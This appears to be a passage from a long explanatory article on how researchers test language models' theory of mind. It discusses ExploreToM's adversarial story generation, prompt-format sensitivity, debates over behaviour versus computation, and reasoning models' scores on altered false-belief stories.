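These averages are the lowest for any set of actions the researchers tried. They cover only first-order questions, and they come from stories that the search selected because the same model had done badly on them. If a teacher tries thousands of questions on a pupil and builds an exam from the ones the pupil got wrong, the pupil can score nothing on it. The exam helps show what the pupil can't do, but the mark isn't an estimate of how much the pupil knows. Chance also lowers the scores, because a story that a model gets right only some of the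 time is more likely to end up in that model's set if the model happened to get it wrong during the search.

The researchers also drew random samples of 1,000 story-question pairs from the stories built against each model, this time including the second-order questions that the search had not targeted. In the table below, each row is a set of stories, and each column is a model that answered questions about them.

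| Stories built against | Llama-3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 57% | 68% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 61% | 32% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68% | 74% | 30% |

GPT-4o's 61% on its own stories is far above 9%, but it isn't a general success rate either, because the search chose those stories for their difficulty. The figure also depends on the mix of questions, some of which have only two possible answers. A general rate would require stories selected without looking at any model's answers, and some agreement about which stories are typical.

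Each model did worst on the stories built against it, as one would expect, but GPT-4o also got 32% of the questions wrong on stories built against Llama and 26% on those built against Mixtral. Chance errors peculiar to one model would not carry over to another, so the search was finding weaknesses that the models shared.

These scores are for bare lists of actions. ExploreToM can also have a language model turn each list into a more natural story, which raised Llama's accuracy by 12 points on average, to 61%. For one set of actions, in which people move things between containers and rooms, it rose from 12% to 73%. The researchers noticed that the rewriting sometimes made the characters' mental states more explicit. Pi and colleagues had added the same kind of help one phrase at a time. Some of the rise may also come from selection, since the search had picked lists that Llama failed in their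 original wording, and the rewritten stories gave it another attempt. The rewriting also made some answers less clear. Human agreement with the answer key fell to 89%, so the researchers used the rewritten stories for training but not as a test.

### Losing track, or expecting a mistake

ExploreToM calls a question "interesting" if the right answer depends on whose belief it asks about. Every character would give the same answer to an "uninteresting" question, so a model can get it right just by tracking where people and things are. GPT-4o answered 58% of the interesting questions correctly and 37% of the uninteresting ones. The gap was similar for Llama-3.1 70B (49% and 31%) and Mixtral (45% and 26%).

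If the models' main difficulty had been keeping different people's perspectives apart, they should have done better on the questions where perspectives didn't matter. Sclar and colleagues include reliable state tracking among the skills that models lack, and argue that improving it may be a crucial prerequisite for theory of mind. This diagnosis differs from that of Sclar's 2023 paper, which referred to a lack of theory of mind in its title and included little about simpler failures.

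Another possible explanation is that models answer as if somebody must be mistaken. GPT-4 seemed to do this in 2023, when it did badly on true-belief controls, which closely resemble questions on which everyone agrees. In one of ExploreToM's published examples, Sarah puts a prototype in a filing cabinet and David leaves. Mark comes in and moves the prototype to a wooden chest while Sarah is still in the room. GPT-4o correctly answered that David would look in the cabinet and Mark in the chest, but it wrongly answered that Sarah would look in the cabinet. It may have failed to track that she was still in the room, or it may have followed the familiar plot in which the person who put the object away is wrong about where it is. The characters' answers differ in this example, so it counts as interesting, but the same two explanations could apply to errors on the uninteresting questions.

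The selection of stories also complicates the comparison. The search favored stories where failures were easiest to find, and it may have found more failures on the uninteresting questions. GPT-4o's 21-point gap applies to the stories the search collected, and it might be smaller or even reversed in ordinary stories.

A more direct test is to do the tracking for the model and see what errors remain. Yi and colleagues did this in *PDDL-MIND*, the first version of their 2026 paper. A language model translates the story into seven kinds of action, such as moving, opening and telling, in a formal language that planning programs use. A program discards any action that is impossible at that point and works out the situation after each remaining one. The language model then answers the question using this record. On MuMa-ToM, a set of questions about people interacting, GPT-4o scored 42% when reasoning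 step by step and 89% with the record, compared with 93.5% for humans.

The averages obscure differences between types of question. In the stories about people looking for things around the house, GPT-4o answered 85% of belief questions correctly without help, and the record raised this only to 91%. Its score on questions about what the person wanted rose from 43.5% to 86%, so most of the gain on that test came from inferring goals. On MuMa-ToM, however, the score on belief questions rose from 58% to 89%.

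These numbers support Yi and colleagues' view that unreliable tracking is to blame, at least on the tests they used. They estimate that with perfect tracking GPT-4o would still get about 8% of the questions wrong, far fewer than it gets wrong without help. But their record also covers what each person has seen and heard, so a model that needs it may be bad at remembering where things are or bad at working out who knows about them. ExploreToM's uninteresting questions come closer to isolating the memory problem, but *PDDL-MIND* did not test models on ExploreToM.

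Other evidence suggests that tracking isn't the whole problem. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) generated stories of 100 events and asked two questions about each story that had the same answer. One took the form "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" and the other asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. In a 2026 update that included GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5, every model did better on the second question, which fits what Jung and colleagues had found on ToMi. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the second question tells the model which event to look for, and finding that event is part of answering the first. Still, a model that can answer the second question has tracked Alice's movements well enough, so its mistake on the first must have another cause.

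### Training on the stories

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues argued against training models on ToMi. ExploreToM provided much more varied training data, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, a small model, on 79,700 examples that included both bare lists and rewritten stories. They then tested the model on five sets of questions from other groups and from their own earlier work. OpenToM is scored from 0 to 1, unlike the other sets.

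| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The model's general abilities hardly suffered. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 69% to 67%.

The gains seem to be larger on tests that more closely resemble the training data. ExploreToM includes every kind of action in ToMi's stories, and Hi-ToM extends ToMi with deeper questions. The improvement on ToMi shows that the model learned to handle a family of stories that includes ToMi's, which is a weaker result than applying a skill to an unfamiliar kind of problem. The gains were small on BigToM and OpenToM, which have more varied stories written with the help of language models.

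The training produced no gain on FANToM. The researchers attribute this to the length of FANToM's conversations, which can exceed 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the training texts had at most 300. That is plausible, but the result doesn't show whether the training would have helped with shorter conversations. The near-zero score presumably also reflects FANToM's all-correct scoring, which would hide a modest improvement on individual questions.

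In a further experiment that supports the training, the researchers fine-tuned five models on sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the stories had at least one interesting question. A high share was crucial for doing well on ToMi. Practice with the format was evidently not enough, and the model needed examples in which people's beliefs differed. The objection in 2023 was to narrow data, and ExploreToM was an attempt to supply broader data, so the change since then is less of a reversal than it looks.

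Later attempts with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer, had mixed results. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) trained models on questions up to third order, and they improved on Hi-ToM, ToMi and ExploreToM. A small model with half a billion parameters went from 24% to 86% on Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, which were not part of its training.

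*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) gives a reason to distrust such jumps. After training on first- to third-order questions from Hi-ToM, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 73% on first-order questions, 78% on second-order, 87% on third-order and 94% on the unseen fourth-order ones. Deeper questions should be harder for anyone who works through each layer of belief. Sarangi and Salam think it much more likely that the model was exploiting a regularity in Hi-ToM's templates that helps more on deeper questions.

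They also trained the same model on 900 ExploreToM examples. Its accuracy on other ExploreToM stories rose from 58% to 85%, but OpenToM stayed at about 60%, Hi-ToM fell from 44% to 37%, and a two-choice version of FANToM's belief question fell from 27% to 14.5%. Guessing would score 50% on two-choice questions, so the training appears to have reinforced a systematic mistake. In Sclar's experiment, the Hi-ToM score rose by 29 points. The two results don't contradict each other, because her experiment used almost 90 times as many examples, a different model and a different kind of training. Together they suggest that training on ExploreToM's stories can improve a model's scores on similar tests, but that a model can also improve on ExploreToM without improving on those tests.

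This is roughly what Ullman had hoped to avoid in 2023 by not publishing a generator. He worried that a model could learn "a smooth tiling of the space of possible examples", covering it so densely that the model could handle any new example by its similarity to those it had already seen. In a footnote, he apologised to future researchers because his eight altered stories would probably contribute to the problem.

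Sclar and colleagues built and released such a generator. They argue that ExploreToM can search for new stories to test each new model, so it matters less if old ones leak into the training data. This is a good answer to memorisation, and the search would also find cases that a model's learned patterns don't cover. It doesn't settle what a successful model has learned, because every new story follows the same programmed rules. With enough practice, a model could learn that people outside a room keep their old beliefs, that a secret watcher updates theirs, and so on for each rule, until the search found no more failures.

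To find out what such a model had learned, researchers would need changes that the generator can't make, such as Ullman's best-known alteration, a transparent container. ExploreToM's prompt for a story's containers specifies that they must be opaque, so a model could master the stories and still predict that Sam believes there is chocolate in a clear bag of popcorn.

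## What counts as evidence of social reasoning

Sclar does not appear to have published a definition of what a language model must do to show theory of mind. Sclar's personal page lists "accurately characterizing and quantifying models' skills" as an interest, and the résumé gives the dissertation title as *Structure-Guided Approaches for Robust Language Model Reasoning*, but neither states a position on the dispute. Sclar's papers state part of a standard and apply the rest without stating it as a rule.

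### What the papers state and what they apply

The plainest statement comes from a study of prompt layout, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. Before crediting a model with a general ability such as theory of mind, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) thought it crucial to consider whether its performance holds up when irrelevant features of the prompt change. In the abstract of the ExploreToM paper, Sclar and colleagues add that existing tests rely on "limited datasets with simple patterns", which can make models look more capable than they are. They also argue for searching out new stories for each new model, so that it can't have seen the test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also raises this concern and considers it likely that GPT-4's training data included the older tests on which it matched or beat people.

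Another requirement, which appears mainly in practice, is that the questions have unambiguous answers. Sclar's group repaired ToMi for this reason in 2023, and Kim and colleagues, including Sclar, did the same for BigToM in their 2025 paper on reasoning models. They found incoherent stories and wrong answers in BigToM, so they had 510 people re-answer a random sample of 600 items and kept only the 249 with more than 90% agreement. Questions on which nearly everyone agrees may also be the easy ones. GPT-4o scored 98% on the remaining items without any special prompting, which leaves little room to distinguish between strong models.

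The other is that scores be reported separately, either for false and true beliefs or for questions that do and don't depend on whose belief is at issue. A single average can hide the fact that a model always assumes somebody is mistaken.

### How much a score depends on layout

The prompt study measured how much accuracy depends on formatting choices that carry no meaning. A test prompt usually labels its parts, with "Passage:" before the text and "Answer:" before the gap for the model to fill. Another researcher might capitalize the labels, drop the colons or put both parts on one line. Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates such variants by changing capitals, separators, spacing and the numbering of options. It does not change the words, so all the variants mean the same thing.

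If *m*(*p*, *D*) is a model's accuracy on test *D* with format *p*, the spread over a set of formats is

max *m*(*pᵢ*, *D*) − min *m*(*pᵢ*, *D*)

Sclar and her coauthors measured how much accuracy varied with prompt format on 53 general language tasks, 19 multiple-choice and 34 classification, using GPT-3.5 and five open models from the Llama 2 and Falcon families. Each prompt contained a few worked examples, which stayed the same while the format changed. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the spread reached as high as 76 points for Llama 2 13B. On a task about classifying stereotypes, replacing two colons with spaces raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Spreads were still large in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

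Testing only ten formats understates the problem, but running hundreds of formats on every question takes a lot of computation. Their program, FormatSpread, uses half its evaluations to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. It tries a format on a small batch of questions and updates its estimate of that format's accuracy. It then picks the next format by drawing at random from its current estimates, so it tests promising formats on more questions. Across 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

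The effects were also hard to predict. When the researchers changed a format in two small steps, accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both about a third of the time, which is what a random ordering would give. Testing two or three formats is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in the others. Changing the format could also reverse which model did better. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time.

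A single score is therefore one draw from a range that the researcher hasn't seen. The prompt's layout may contribute to a pass or a failure, and Ullman found that an extra space changed one of GPT-3.5's answers. Layout is an unlikely explanation for GPT-4's fall from 97.5% to 0% on Kosinski's moved-object stories when the containers became transparent, because that drop is well beyond the widest spread for GPT-3.5. It could more plausibly explain a gap of five or ten points between two models, and much of the theory-of-mind literature reports gaps of about that size. However, none of the 53 tasks tested theory of mind, and the models date from 2022 and 2023, so the exact figures shouldn't be assumed to hold for theory-of-mind tests or newer models.

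Answering correctly after a change of format is also weaker evidence of social reasoning than answering correctly after a change to the story. A new layout doesn't change the right answer, so a model that answered "chocolate" to every question would be perfectly robust to formatting. But if the story is altered so that the bag is transparent, the right answer changes, and the model has to change its answer too.

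Sclar and colleagues recommend that researchers report a range of scores across formats when comparing models, but accept that one format is enough for someone building a product around a model. Kim, Sclar and colleagues give one score per setup in their 2025 paper on reasoning models. They mention in a footnote that the reasoning models received extra formatting instructions and scored significantly lower without them.

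### Behaviour, process and use

Shapira and colleagues hold that passing a benchmark is necessary for theory of mind but not sufficient. Robustness tests are useful for checking the necessary condition because they give a model more chances to fail. But the formatting results make that condition harder to apply, since it is unclear whether a model that passes in one layout and fails in another has met it. Requiring success in every layout and every altered story would be too strict, because people also make mistakes on the altered stories. A sensible standard would be roughly the human success rate across the layouts people actually use.

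Ullman would allow doubt even about a model that passed every test. If a motion detector triggers a recording that wishes you a nice day, you can ignore it without being rude, although ignoring a person who said the same words would be rude. The behaviour is the same, but what produced it is different. He also thinks researchers should presume that a model lacks theory of mind until the evidence is strong, because people readily see minds where there are none. He still believes that any human mental ability, including theory of mind, could in principle run on silicon, and points to existing computer models of belief reasoning.

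In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish between matching human behaviour and matching the computation behind it. Suppose a person sees an action *A* and infers a mental state *M* by a mental procedure *f*, while a model sees the same action and infers *M′* by a procedure *f′*. The model matches the person's behaviour if *M* = *M′*, and the person's computation if *f* = *f′*. Hu and colleagues read most of the positive findings as answers about behaviour and most of the negative ones as attempts to test computation, so both camps can be right.

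Their example is the mirror test, in which psychologists put a red dot on an animal's forehead and place the animal in front of a mirror. If it touches its own head, that suggests it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for animals. Kosinski's dilemma, that either the models have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it, fails for the same reason.

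Robustness tests can settle the question about behaviour, provided that people take them too, but they can only rule out hypotheses about computation. The fine-tuned GPT-3 whose performance collapsed on Sclar's new plots can't have been using a general procedure for tracking beliefs. Success would have ruled out one shortcut but left many possible procedures, most of them not human. Nobody has established what *f* is, either. People may reason from a theory of how minds work, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or read mental states fairly directly from visible cues. Hu and colleagues describe all of these proposals without choosing between them. While the human procedure remains unknown, it is hard to judge whether any model matches it.

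Some of their practical advice bears on Sclar's method. They warn of "training away", in which a company adds each published failure to a model's training, much as someone might patch a multiplication table one missing entry at a time. New test items don't fully solve this for models that people can reach only through a company's servers, because the company may collect the items as researchers submit them. They recommend using models whose weights are public and fixed. Llama and Mixtral, two of the three models that ExploreToM's researchers attacked, fit that description. They also want researchers to name the other skills a test demands and add controls for them. ExploreToM's "uninteresting" questions, which require state tracking but no comparison of beliefs, roughly serve as such controls.

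All these standards concern answers to questions about other people. In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) describe an objection by Matthew Riemer and colleagues (2025) that what matters is whether a model adapts its own behaviour to a partner. In their example, language models play Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who always plays Rock. The models can reliably predict the next move but struggle to switch to Paper.

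Rewording a story could not satisfy Riemer's standard, because the model never has to act on its answer. The example can also mislead in the other direction, because a model that predicts Rock but doesn't play Paper has read its opponent correctly and may have failed at planning. Sclar had worked on this kind of test before the dispute began. According to Sclar's résumé, a 2022 project built a game-like environment in which agents needed theory of mind to do well. Agents trained by trial and error benefited from explicitly modelling one another but scored less than half as much as simple hand-written rules. The agents were not language models, and Sclar's later tests of language models use stories and conversations.

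### Reasoning models on altered stories

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in text before answering, can be used to test how durable the 2023 failures were. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave several of these models a set of psychological tests. The models answered almost every question about the standard Sally and Anne stories correctly, at both first and second order. In case the models had trained on Ullman's stories, the researchers then wrote new ones using the principles of seven of his eight alterations, and asked two questions about each. A correct answer with correct reasoning scored 1, and an answer that was nearly correct, or that the model corrected when asked to explain it, scored 0.5. The table shows the average score across the two questions.

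| Alteration | Claude, reasoning on | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparent container, misleading label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Character can't use the label | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A trusted friend reveals the contents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Character filled and labelled the container | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
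| Transparent containers, object moved | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Object "on" the containers, then moved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Character hears about the move | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Claude with reasoning got full marks on five of the seven alterations. Without reasoning, it often made mistakes. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. Claude answered that he believes the box contains shoes, then reversed its answer when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and that reasoning helps it find the right answer more reliably. They doubt that reasoning training adds a new kind of social reasoning.

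That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it. They rely on earlier research in which such training made models better at finding answers that the untrained version could already reach in repeated attempts. Testing this for theory of mind would require comparing a reasoning model with the model it started from, giving each many tries per question. Claude with reasoning switched off is not that earlier model, as the authors acknowledge. Asking a model "why?" can also, by itself, suggest to the model that it has made a mistake.

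The two rows of near-zero scores are for the same alterations that GPT-4 failed in Shapira's data. de Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require picturing the scene, which is easy for people and hard for a system that works in text. Yet the models mostly answered correctly when the container was transparent and the story involved a label, which also requires working out what someone can see. Claude's reasoning on the "on" story suggests a different explanation. It included the fact that Adu, the returning character, didn't know what had happened in his absence, and it classified the story as "a classic false belief task". Claude then answered that he would go to the old location, but its reasoning left out that he would see the flower as he came in. With only one story per alteration, this is only a clue, but it looks very like the habit that Ullman suspected in 2023.

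Nickel and colleagues asked older models far more questions. They wrote seven scenarios and altered them in up to ten ways, five of which came from Ullman, making 1,088 questions. They tested six open models from 2023 and 2024. They left out reasoning models because they wanted to grade the reasoning step by step and couldn't control its format. Average accuracy was 67% on unaltered false-belief questions, 39% with transparent containers and 33% when "in" became "on". Asking the models to track the character's belief after each sentence raised the score on unaltered stories to 90% but lowered the score for "on" to 24%.

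One of their new alterations shows how easily such tests can come to require other skills. Esther receives a gift box that rattles as if it held small sweets. The card says that her parents are sure she will like it, and she once told them that chocolate truffles are the only sweets she enjoys. She should infer that the box holds truffles, though it holds licorice. The models averaged 38% on this alteration and 26% with step-by-step tracking. A reader has to combine several clues about what the parents know, and the researchers didn't test people, so it is unclear how many would get it right. Each model's score on each alteration also seems to rest on 14 questions or fewer, so one answer can move a score by 7 points or more.

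Nickel and colleagues graded the reasoning steps, which gave them some evidence about process that the other robustness tests lack. Correct chains of beliefs tended to go with correct final answers, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.58. They infer that the models mostly follow the reasoning they write down, and fail because it contains errors. This evidence comes closest to addressing Ullman's question about what produces an answer, but it is still indirect, because an easy story could lead to both a good chain and a good answer without one causing the other.

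### More reasoning, different mistakes

The 2025 results from Kim and colleagues show why separate scores matter. De Haan's group cites them as evidence that reasoning helps, while Kim's group concluded that reasoning models do not consistently beat ordinary models that receive a request to think step by step. Both can point to the same figures for ParaphrasedToMi, the reworded stories from 2023:

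| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 76% | 58% | 67% |
| GPT-4o with thought-tracing | 84.5% | 67.5% | 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% | 73% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
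| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |

More reasoning effort raised o3-mini's accuracy on false-belief questions from 62.5% to nearly 100%, but its accuracy on true-belief questions fell by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged. The extra reasoning made the model more likely to say a character was mistaken, but no better at telling when that was true. By contrast, more effort improved o1's accuracy on true-belief questions. Some of the true-belief errors may also come from the test's loose substitutes for "entered".

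Thought-tracing, the method that did best here, was developed for this paper. It goes through a story step by step and keeps four guesses, in plain language, about what a character believes. A language model estimates how likely the character's next action would be under each guess, and the program gives more weight to the guesses that make the action more likely. At the end, the model receives a summary of the guesses along with the story. The design follows Bayesian theory of mind, a leading account of how people infer what others think, so it is meant to match human computation, as Hu and colleagues ask. But the program supplies the overall procedure, so the gain doesn't show that GPT-4o follows a similar one unaided. Without the step that works out what the character perceived, GPT-4o's score fell by 16 points.

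The 2023 thesis was that simply scaling up models will not give them theory of mind. If this was a forecast that later models would keep failing basic tests, these results count strongly against it, because DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and Claude all passed the second-order Sally and Anne stories. If it was a claim about scale alone, the newer scores hardly test it, because reasoning models differ from their predecessors in training as well as size. Scores certainly depend on more than size. In Nickel and colleagues' data, Llama 2 and Llama 3 both have 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), yet Llama 2 scored 61.5% on the unaltered stories and Llama 3 scored 100%. Both scored 20% on the "on" stories.
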